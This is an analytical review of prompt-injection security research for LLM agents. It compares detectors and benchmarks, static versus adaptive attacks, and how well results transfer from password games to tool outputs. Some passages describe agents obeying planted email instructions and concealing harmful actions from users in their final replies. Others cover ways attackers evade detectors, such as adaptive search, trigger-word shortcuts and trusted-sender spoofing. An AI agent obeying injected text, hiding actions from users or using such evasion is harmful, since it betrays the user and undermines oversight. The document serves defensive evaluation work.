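A rule that works in a game can fail on emails. Suppose a detector flags any text that asks the reader to do something. In a hypothetical game with 200 messages, 190 are attacks, and all of them ask for something. Even if the rule also flags the other ten, 95% of its alarms are real. In a hypothetical inbox of 200 emails, 40 ask for something, and one of those is an attack. The rule still catches every attack, but 39 of its 40 alarms are false. The share of real alarms falls partly because attacks are rarer in the inbox, but also because ordinary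 emails often make requests. The rule flags about 20% of the harmless emails, whereas it would flag almost no encyclopaedia articles, which seldom ask the reader for anything.

Under the definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an injection occurs only when an instruction comes from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective. A recipe that tells a cooking agent to bake at 350°F is not an injection because, although the recipe is an unauthorised source, following it serves the user's objective. A detector that sees only the recipe cannot check whether an action serves that objective.

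In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested whether two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard detector could tell apart the emails in 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version claimed an authority that the user had not granted. The detectors' AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random suspect email above a random non-suspect one, was 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. This is a harsh test, because the detectors were trained to catch cruder attacks and neither email looks like one, but office agents read emails of this kind all day.

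The agents also did badly. When the user had asked only for a summary, an agent running Llama 3.3 still replied to about half of the emails, whether or not the emails claimed any authority. A version of the model trained with SecAlign replied to more than 85%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training taught it to resist the usual patterns of injection but little about what a user has permitted.

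They also argue that no fixed rule can solve the problem. If an email says that the department head has approved a refund, a rule must either ignore such claims, which will block real approvals, or accept them, which will let false ones through. The argument is informal, and it holds only if the agent has no way to check the claim, such as by looking up the approval.

Detectors built for email both miss attacks and flag harmless text. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) examined a sample of one detector's errors and found that 44% were missed attacks, many of which resembled routine meeting confirmations. On a separate set of harmless texts, ordinary technical instructions were the largest group of false alarms (30%).

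### Retrying, hiding and being read

Unlike a Gandalf player, the attacker in Zhang and colleagues' threat model plants his text in advance. He knows roughly which decisions it may affect, but not the user's exact task, and he cannot watch the agent work. A success rate per game session includes a player's trial and error, so it does not measure how often this attacker would succeed.

Repeating an attack helps the attacker even without feedback. When CAISI ran each of its five attacks 25 times, the average share that succeeded at least once was 80%, up from 57% on a single attempt. If every goal had succeeded 57% of the time on each independent attempt, the figure would have been almost 100%. Some goals evidently kept failing however often CAISI tried, so how much retrying helps depends on the attacker's goal.

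A hidden attack may also have to escape the user's notice. In 32 of the 41 scenarios in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user a final reply with no sign of it. Many attacks that got the agent to take the action failed because the reply revealed it. No password game has this requirement. How much concealment matters in practice depends on the user. Few people read an agent's log of tool calls, and a payment may have gone through before anyone reads the reply.

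Finally, a hidden instruction can work only if the agent reads it. If r is the probability that the agent reads it, and s is the probability that the attack then succeeds, the overall probability of success is r × s. In a game r is always 1, and most benchmarks in effect set it to 1 too. Zhang and colleagues, for example, pair each attack with a task that leads the agent to it, and state that they measure the attack's effect assuming the agent reaches it. Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often planted text would take effect and left that to later work. If s is 20%, an attack on a web page that the agent opens in one task out of 50 succeeds 0.4% of the time, while an attack in an email to an agent that reads every message succeeds 20% of the time.

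### Differences that help the defender

Several of these differences make the attacker's job harder, so a game could overstate the danger to an agent. Suppose the model is equally weak in both settings, and each attempt it reads has an independent 30% chance of success. A player who makes eight attempts has about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7<sup>8</sup>). A planted text that the agent has a 50% chance of reading, and reads at most once, has a 15% chance of success.

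Even tests designed for agents can give attackers too much help. Dziemian and colleagues showed competitors the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for. They describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The defender of an agent can also use the source of each piece of text, which is no help in a game because all the untrusted text comes from one player. The software can record which tool returned each piece of text and block payments triggered by emails from outside the company. Chang and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the company can get past this check by sending email from a trusted address, and that a system that blocks all influence from outside sources will fail at tasks that need them.

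The attacker's handicaps may be smaller than they look. CAISI found that attacks developed in AgentDojo's simulated office also worked in its banking, travel and chat environments, so detailed knowledge of the target mattered less than one might expect. An attacker can also subscribe to a commercial agent and practise on it in private. If he doesn't care whom he hits, even a low success rate may be enough. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, about 50 of every 10,000 emails read by agents would succeed.

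Fewer retries, a watchful user and unread content mostly make attacks less successful against every defence. They make a game score a bad estimate of risk, but the game might still show a developer which of two defences is better. Differences in the speaker, the surrounding text and the harmless text are more serious because they can reverse that ranking. In a password game, where every message has the same sender, a detector that flags requests will beat one that checks who sent them, but it will probably lose in an inbox.

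## The case that any fixed set of attacks misleads

The first two views disagree about how much an attack's location and goal matter. On a third view, it matters more whether the attacker can respond to the defence. A **static attack set** is a list of attacks written before the defence under test and never adjusted to it. An **adaptive attacker** changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Hidden instructions in an agent benchmark can be just as static as old Gandalf prompts, so a developer who switches from Gandalf prompts to the benchmark may only replace one misleading score with another.

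Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says that agent benchmarks give a "false sense of security" for this reason. His firm, Gray Swan, runs public attack contests, so it has an interest in the argument. But Anthropic gives the same warning about fixed datasets in its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis (2026) quote in *AutoPI*.

Let s(a) be the probability that attack a succeeds against a given defence. A static test measures the average of s(a) over a fixed list of attacks. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one attack that works, so he cares about the largest s(a) he can find. The average over a list cannot exceed the maximum over all possible attacks, and may be far below it. For example, if a defence always stops 99 of 100 listed attacks but the other one works every time, the average attack success rate is only 1%.

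### Twelve defences, tested again

The best-known evidence is in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The paper re-tested twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. It tested seven of them on AgentDojo as additions to several different models. The static attack was AgentDojo's standard template. The adaptive attack was an automated search that revised its attempts after seeing the results, with up to 800 tries per scenario. Four of the seven defences are detectors: Protect AI's, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's commercial Model Armor. MELON, another of the seven, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls.

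| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Repeated instruction | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
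| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The other five did no better. Meta-SecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2%, but it rose to 96% under these attacks. StruQ, which also trains the model to ignore planted instructions, failed in every case tested. So did Data Sentinel, a detector previously reported to miss almost no injections. RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, and attacks on them succeeded 98% and 100% of the time. These rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the twelve defences.

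The static scores in the table are less misleading than the headline suggests, at least on Gemini. There, they correctly showed that spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor did almost nothing, and the two defences with a static rate of zero also had the two lowest adaptive rates. A developer could have used the scores to choose reasonably well between defences, but would have badly underestimated the risk by treating PIGuard's 0% as an estimate of it. On GPT-5 Mini, the static scores were useless both for choosing a defence and for estimating risk.

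Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search broke 69%, while each was broken by at least one participant. The best participant who tried all 29 broke 75%.

Success rates per attempt were much lower. In the scenario used to test MELON, 11.1% of attempts against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded without the defence and 0.4% with it. MELON did not stop everyone, but the lower rate matters if an attacker gets only a few tries. In the PromptGuard scenario, attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with the detector (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). That probably reflects who was playing and how much practice they had, so the MELON comparison needs some caution too.

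### The same agent, with new attacks

CAISI had published a simpler comparison nine months earlier, in January 2025. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks much better than its predecessor. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

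This is good evidence for the third view because both attacks were hidden instructions aimed at the same model in the same environment. A developer who had avoided game data and used an agent benchmark would still have seen 11%. The new attacks also worked on separate tasks, so they were not merely fitted to the examples the red teamers had practised on.

### How a static score decays

Static scores also become less informative over time, partly because developers learn from published attacks. Google catalogues newly discovered attacks on its Workspace products and builds defences against them. Dziemian and colleagues gave AI companies the attacks that had beaten their models. This is sensible, but it can lower the success rate of known attacks without making a model much safer against others. Suppose 40% of all attacks succeed, and training then teaches the model to stop nine-tenths of the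 successful attacks on a public list but no others. The success rate for the list falls to 4%, while new attacks still succeed 40% of the time.

Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to other attacks. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which developers trained a model on additional attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

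Models also improve for other reasons, and an old attack may then fail against all of them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, found that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Even a defence that did nothing would get a nearly perfect score there.

Attacks written for old models are especially likely to lose their value. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. If a model from 2026 resists Tensor Trust attacks written against GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is little evidence that it would resist attacks written for it. The attacks that researchers can safely publish may be weaker still. The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released openly had all failed against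 every closed model they tried.

Some benchmarks used attacks that were easy to block from the start. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) had a language model remove suspicious text from tool outputs before the agent read them. With GPT-4o as the agent, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 58% to zero, and they concluded that the benchmark needed stronger attacks. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 69% to 16%. Part of the remaining 16% came from a scoring error that counted any use of certain tools as a successful attack, even when the tool did something harmless.

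Not every fixed set of attacks decays, since *AgentCanary* (2026) still found large differences between current models on a fixed set of direct injections. Its evolving attacks were harder for most models to resist but made some agents more cautious.

### More tries, or better ones?

An adaptive attacker usually gets more attempts than a static test allows, which helps even without feedback. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li report that an automated attacker had success rates of 0% to 1% in its first round and 8.3% to 19.0% over 15 rounds. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 rounds would succeed about 14% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>) without any adaptation. At 0.5% per round, the figure would be 7%. Repetition could therefore explain much of the rise, but almost none of it where the first-round rate was zero.

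Damianakis and Psounis's results help separate the two effects. Against an agent running Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, AgentDojo's standard attack broke 10.4% of scenarios in one try. Adding 132 varied attacks per scenario, written without feedback from the agent, raised this to 24.4%. A different strategy, which revised failed attempts, broke 67.0% within 529 tries. It had four times as many tries, so the comparison is not exact, but feedback seems to have mattered a good deal.

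Adapting the attack mattered much less against a stronger model. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the standard attack broke four of 97 scenarios and the best adaptive attacker broke six, so the static score was nearly right. However, the attackers all ran on open models with at most 35 billion parameters, and a stronger attacker or a group of skilled people might have found more. Google's tests of defences for Gemini 2.0 also gave mixed results, with adaptive attacks raising the success rate in 16 of 24 cases, according to SecurityWeek.

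A weakness of adaptive testing is that the score depends on the attacker as well as the defence. PIGuard stopped every static attack in Ma and colleagues' tests. Their adaptive attacker, which revised its attack six times and received only the success rate of each version, succeeded 28.0% of the time against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini but 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues' search reached 71% against the same detector on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with many more tries and access to the detector's confidence scores. None of these figures is PIGuard's true failure rate, and an attacker who plants a single email and never learns what happened to it may succeed less often than all three.

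A low score for an adaptive attacker may simply mean that the attacker was bad. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a new defence and describes an attempt to test it with an adaptive attacker, but in most configurations the attacker never received any reward to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to static attacks, which seems right.

Comparisons of static and adaptive attacks can also be unfair to the defence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign had low attack success rates under static attacks but rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive ones. The static rates cover 420 cases, while the adaptive rates cover a subset of 40 labelled vulnerable in the paper. That selection may explain some of the gap.

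### Failures without an adaptive attacker

Defences often do poorly even against fixed attacks that nobody had tuned to them, so adaptation is not the whole problem. The planted instructions that got past the repeated instruction in Penman's tests were fixed, as were the business emails that Prompt Guard misjudged and the injections in tool outputs that some detectors miss.

The user's request can change the result even when the attack stays the same. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user left for outside content to decide, from entering an exact new address the user had given to doing everything on a to-do list the agent had not yet read. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, the static attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on tasks that left the action open, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% on the two more specific kinds. An agent benchmark with mostly precise requests would therefore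 understate the risk to users who delegate more, even if its attacks were adaptive.

Unfamiliarity may better explain both kinds of failure, since defences do worse against attacks and in settings unlike those their developers had in mind. An adaptive attacker finds unfamiliar cases efficiently, but a new data format or a different sort of user request can also produce them by accident. On this account, the third view complements the second, because a developer needs to test with hidden instructions in realistic content and also needs someone who keeps changing them.

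Players in a live password game adapt to the defence, so in this respect the game is a better security test than an agent benchmark with one fixed attack template. But the prompts that the organisers later release are just another static attack set.

Adaptive testing can also be indirect. Nasr and colleagues' contest was a game with points and prizes, run by people from HackAPrompt, but the players' text reached the agent inside a tool's output. Dziemian and colleagues also built a fixed benchmark of 2,679 attacks from a live contest, and they plan further contests each quarter to keep it current.

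### What fixed tests are still good for

A static test gives everyone the same attacks, so it is useful for checking whether a software update has broken a defence or whether two teams can reproduce a result. Ma and colleagues object that the human part of Nasr and colleagues' method is neither reproducible nor scalable. Developers also learn more when a defence fails a static test than when it passes. If an old public attack still works, they have found a real weakness without paying for a red team.

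Fixed tests are better suited to measuring false alarms, because people who write ordinary emails are not trying to trick the detector. The harmless texts still need updating when the agent's work changes. In Nasr and colleagues' results, adding either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Measuring this drop required no attacks, and many developers would reject either detector because of it, before considering how well the detector copes with an adaptive attacker.

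Some defences also limit what an adaptive attacker can do. CaMeL, for example, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues left out defences of this kind because attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios, however they were worded. They also say that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce how much an agent can do. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison on AgentDojo, which uses CaMeL's published figures, CaMeL allowed no successful attacks but completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83% for an undefended agent.

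## Do detectors that catch game attacks catch injections in tool outputs?

The cleanest test would be to train one detector on game attacks and another on something else, then run both on a working agent's tool outputs. Neither of the two main studies does exactly this. *When Benchmarks Lie* trains classifiers on 18 pooled datasets, including attacks from a password game, and tests them on datasets left out of their training. Liu ran fifteen previously released detectors on recorded tool outputs. Both studies found that a high score on one dataset is a poor predictor of the score on another. There is less evidence about game data in particular, and part of it comes from a test that was probably too easy.

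### Testing on an unfamiliar dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin, uses linear probes, which are classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input instead of the text itself. Fomin works at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. He ran each text through Llama-3.1-8B, recorded the last layer's activations at the end of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression on these to separate attacks from harmless text. The texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary emails, chat requests, the Mosscap attacks and three sets of indirect injections. One of those sets comes from BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions in emails, tables, code and other content.

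Fomin compared two kinds of test. In ordinary cross-validation, he shuffled all the texts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing. In the held-out-dataset test, he trained on every dataset except one, tested on that one, and repeated this for each dataset in turn. (With Gandalf counted as part of Mosscap, there were 17 rounds.)

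The probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 across the held-out datasets. This means it ranked a random attack below a random harmless text about once in 250 times on familiar datasets and once in 11 on new ones. Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models, and the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Six of the datasets have their own test split, so accuracy on each can be compared with and without that dataset in the training data.

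| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy when familiar | Accuracy when held out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosscap | Game attacks | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | Harmless business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

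The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. Fomin labelled everything in Mosscap as an attack, so accuracy on Mosscap is the share of attacks caught, and the share missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The Enron result matters more for an email agent. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when it had trained on others from the same collection and 17.4% when it had not. At the higher rate, the probe would stop about 85% of tasks that involve reading ten harmless emails, if errors were independent.

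The Mosscap result shows how well a classifier recognises game attacks after training on everything else, including injections in emails. It is easy to misread, because most developers want to know the reverse, which is how well a classifier trained on game attacks recognises injections in emails.

In an appendix, Fomin reports a more relevant test, in which he held out all three indirect datasets at once and trained the probe on Mosscap, jailbreaks, harmful requests and several mixed collections. Its accuracy on the indirect datasets was 61.6%, compared with 62.3% when he held them out one at a time. Training on other indirect injections therefore made almost no difference on average, which is mildly encouraging for people who have only direct attacks. But Mosscap was one of many sources of attacks in the training data, so we can't tell from this test how much it contributed. At its usual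 setting, the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless text, which is far too much for most agents.

Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. InjecAgent, another of the indirect datasets, places its attacks in the responses of simulated tools. When InjecAgent was held out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of these attacks, while the same kind of probe on a small Qwen model caught none. Cross-validation scores were above 0.99 for both models, so they would not have warned a developer that the Qwen probe would fail.

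### Dataset shortcuts

A classifier can do well on a familiar dataset by relying on cues specific to that dataset, which Fomin calls dataset shortcuts, instead of recognising attacks. Suppose every email in a training pool is harmless and every message about a password is an attack. A classifier that learns only to pass emails and flag messages about passwords will make no mistakes on that pool. But it will then pass an email that contains a planted instruction and flag an employee's question about how to reset her password.

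Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset in the pool a text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Most of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so for these, identifying the dataset is enough to tell whether a text is an attack.

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features that people can often interpret. He then measured how far the probe's weight on each feature survived the removal of a dataset. If w<sub>j</sub> is the weight on feature j with all datasets present, and w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> is the weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

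r<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> (w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub>)

A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.1 without Mosscap, retention is at most 0.05, and the feature mainly identified Mosscap examples. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Six of these depended on Mosscap, more than on any other dataset. The cut-off of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, and the share of the 50 that count as shortcuts ranges from 14% to 56% with other reasonable choices.

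Fomin does not claim that shortcuts explain the drop on new datasets. When he removed the 14 features, the average AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. He also tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. One remedy removed the directions in the activations that best identified each dataset. It raised accuracy on the LLMail-Inject emails by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. The features that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so it is hard to remove one set without damaging the other.

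Detectors can also use single words as shortcuts. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, compared word frequencies in attacks and harmless prompts and picked out 113 words typical of attacks. They had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing these words. The first version of Meta's Prompt Guard classified fewer than 1% of the sentences correctly, and Protect AI's second detector classified 57% correctly.

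Li and Liu built a detector, now known as PIGuard, to avoid this problem. They trained a first version, gave it every token in its vocabulary one at a time, and noted which ones it classified as attacks. A single token can hardly be an attack, so the flagged tokens were probably trigger words. They added 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. Accuracy on the 339 sentences rose from 64% to 87%, and detection of attacks rose from 76% to 77%.

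Game data probably makes such shortcuts more likely, because a developer has to add harmless text from elsewhere, and that text also differs in ways unrelated to attacks.

### A perfect score on game attacks

*When Benchmarks Lie* reports that Prompt Guard 2, the successor to Meta's first detector, caught 100% of what Fomin calls extraction attacks and 37.3% of indirect injections, while flagging only 0.4% of harmless text. These results appear to show that a detector can score perfectly on game attacks and poorly on hidden ones, but both detection rates need qualification.

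The extraction category consists entirely of game data, with 10,000 messages from Mosscap and 114 from Gandalf. Fomin put the same system prompt before each one, giving the model a secret password and forbidding it to reveal the password under any circumstances. According to his appendix, he joined all the messages of a conversation into one text, ran Prompt Guard 2 on it in chunks of up to 512 tokens, and kept the highest score. So the detector probably processed the system prompt along with every game message. If that prompt alone triggered an alarm, the detector would have scored 100% whatever the players typed.

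Fomin did not test whether the system prompt itself triggered the alarms, but there are reasons to suspect it. A game's log normally contains some failed guesses and idle messages, and a detector that responded only to the player's words should have left a few of them unflagged. Protect AI's second detector also caught 100% of the extraction attacks but just 8% of the indirect ones. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 48.5% of the jailbreaks in the same study, though these are typed attacks too. Running the detectors on harmless questions preceded by the same system prompt would show whether the prompt causes the alarms.

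The shared system prompt may also explain some of the Mosscap gap in Fomin's own probe. The probe could learn that this prompt always came with an attack when Mosscap was in the training data, but not when he held Mosscap out. The drop from 99.5% to 79.4% would then be partly due to how he formatted the data, though a developer who trains on game data with its system prompts attached could easily make the same mistake.

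The 37.3% is also hard to interpret. It covers BIPIA and the LLMail-Inject emails but leaves out InjecAgent, the one dataset with tool responses, because Prompt Guard 2 cannot take an agent's tool descriptions as input. BIPIA supplies nearly three-fifths of the remaining attacks. Biswas (2026) points out in *Confidently Wrong* that many of BIPIA's planted instructions are harmless requests, such as recommending a book, and that a detector is arguably right to let them through. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* describes Prompt Guard as a filter for jailbreak-style wording, whether typed by a user or embedded in a document, and recommends a different component for text that subtly gives an agent a new goal. Prompt Guard therefore missed some BIPIA attacks that it was never meant to catch.

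Fomin's claim that his probe does better also calls for caution. He writes in the introduction that probes beat Prompt Guard 2 on indirect attacks when both have the same false-positive rate. But in the appendix, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect attacks and the probe caught 20.5%. The probe leads only at settings that flag more harmless text.

### Typed and planted injections with one threshold

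Biswas compared typed and planted injections without using game data. He set each of three detectors to flag 1% of harmless typed prompts, then applied the same thresholds to documents from BIPIA. He dropped BIPIA's harmless requests and sorted the rest into those that plant scams or misinformation and those that change how the model carries out its task, for example by making it answer in another language.

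| Detector | Typed injections missed | Planted scams and misinformation missed | Planted task changes missed | Harmless documents flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect AI v2 | 55% | 65% | 69% | 40% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M parameters) | 53% | 22% | 69% | 15% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M parameters) | 84% | 90% | 97% | 3% |

All three detectors missed more than half of the typed injections and did even worse on planted task changes. The larger Prompt Guard model did better on planted scams than on typed injections, so hidden text is not always harder to catch.

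The last column shows that a threshold that gave 1% false positives on typed prompts gave 40% on documents for one detector and 3% for another. When Biswas reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents, Protect AI's detector missed at least 98% of both kinds of planted injection. The larger Prompt Guard model missed 68% of the scams and misinformation and 96% of the task changes. A developer who sets a threshold using game data can expect similar problems on documents, whichever attacks the detector recognises.

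Another experiment suggests that the detectors fail for different reasons. Biswas gave them harmlessly worded instructions that change the model's task, first alone and then inside a document. Protect AI's detector gave the instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 alone and 0.07 inside the document. Adding meaningless filler of the same length did not lower the score, so length did not cause the drop. Prompt Guard 2 gave the instructions almost zero in both cases. A test on typed messages would therefore overstate how well Protect AI's detector catches the same instructions in an email, but would correctly show that Prompt Guard 2 misses them.

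The missed attacks usually scored close to zero, with averages between 0.001 and 0.007. Some developers plan to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer, but this would not help here because scores this low would not count as uncertain.

This study is small, with 210 planted injections from a single benchmark. Biswas reports a median input length of 19 tokens, so the inputs hardly resemble a long email thread, and none came from an agent's tool.

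### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Liu tested detectors on the kind of text they would have to check in an agent. Most of it came from AgentDojo, which includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls in the simulated environment without a language model and saved what the tools returned. All 339 outputs, from 97 tasks, were harmless because nobody had planted injections in them.

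Liu then placed one of AgentDojo's standard attacks wherever the environment allows one and ran the same calls again. Liu labeled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version and as harmless if it was identical. This avoids searching the outputs for the attack text, which is unreliable when the text has been re-wrapped. Three attack templates gave 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

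Liu's second agent benchmark was τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. It has no built-in attacks, so Liu added instructions from InjecAgent to product names, assuming that sellers in an online marketplace can write these names. The resulting test set had 584 injected outputs and 1,533 harmless ones. The third test set came from BIPIA and had 2,435 injected and 1,200 harmless emails, tables and pieces of code.

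The table shows eight of the fifteen detectors. The detection rates use a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the same test set. The last two columns give the share of harmless tasks in which each detector, at its default threshold, would flag at least one tool output.

| Detector | BIPIA, detection | AgentDojo, detection | τ-bench, detection | AgentDojo, tasks stopped | τ-bench, tasks stopped |
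| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| Protect AI v1 | 0.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
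| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs. Many harmless outputs scored as high as the attacks, so a threshold high enough to let them through also let through nearly all the attacks.

The AgentDojo detection rates are less precise than they look because, by Liu's counts, the 585 harmless outputs are only 195 different ones, each repeated for three templates. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate therefore depends on roughly the two highest-scoring harmless outputs. This hardly matters for PIGuard, which gave high scores to dozens of them, but it could change the detection rates of other detectors considerably.

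### Whether rankings carry over

A developer who only wants to choose the better of two detectors does not need the exact rates to carry over, as long as the order does. Liu measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If the rankings agree on the order of C pairs and disagree on D pairs, then

tau = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1. Fifteen detectors make 105 pairs.

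| Detection rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BIPIA and AgentDojo | 0.01 | 53 of 105 |
| AgentDojo and τ-bench | 0.28 | 67 of 105 |
| BIPIA and τ-bench | 0.31 | 69 of 105 |

Choosing the detector with the higher BIPIA score was therefore no more likely than chance to identify the better one on AgentDojo. The other two correlations are weakly positive, and neither is statistically distinguishable from zero. With only fifteen detectors, though, even a moderate correlation could easily miss statistical significance, so the results do not show that the rankings are unrelated.

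Rankings on the two agent benchmarks agreed no better than rankings on BIPIA and τ-bench, which counts against simply dividing the problem into documents and tool outputs. Changing the attack wording within one benchmark changed the rankings far less. Liu also tried five other AgentDojo templates, and the published figures give a tau of about 0.85 between the rankings on the two sets. The large changes came when the tools, the data format and the source of the attacks all changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects.

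None of Liu's three test sets contains attacks from a password game, so the correlations are only indirect evidence about games. If BIPIA scores did not predict AgentDojo scores, even though both benchmarks hide instructions in outside content, there is little reason to expect Gandalf scores to do so. This argument by analogy is plausible, but a direct comparison would be better.

### What the detectors learned from

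Liu's explanation for the results is that detectors work on inputs that look like their training data, but only two of the fifteen detectors had enough public data to check this in detail.

PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 labelled inputs from BIPIA. Liu searched the data for exact copies of BIPIA's text attacks and found 65 of the 75 from the training half, but none from the test half, which supplied the attacks for the main results. PIGuard therefore didn't reach 95.1% by memorising the test attacks, but it had been trained on attacks from the same source, planted in the same kinds of emails and tables. Li and Liu had also evaluated PIGuard on BIPIA and on PINT, a collection of prompts that, according to Lakera, includes some inputs from Gandalf.

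PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, though only as short prompts and not inside tool responses. On τ-bench, where every attack sits in a product name, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs whose attack it had seen in training and 55.8% of those whose attack was new to it. Training on the attacks gave it no visible advantage when they appeared in a different kind of text, but only nine attacks were new, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

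This comparison is probably the closest to what a developer with game data faces. A game also supplies attacks as short, separate prompts, and the developer hopes a detector will recognise them inside a record or a web page. But InjecAgent's instructions are not game attacks, and the comparison covers only one detector, PIGuard.

Adding a few structured examples may not be enough. Li and Liu had a language model write 435 injections in 17 formats, including emails, JSON, HTML and tables, and added them to a training set of roughly 77,000 samples in total. Before the correction for trigger words, this raised attack detection from 70% to 76%, but accuracy on the harmless sentences with trigger words fell from 75% to 64%. Training on new forms of attack without matching harmless text seems to have made the detector more likely to flag text in general.

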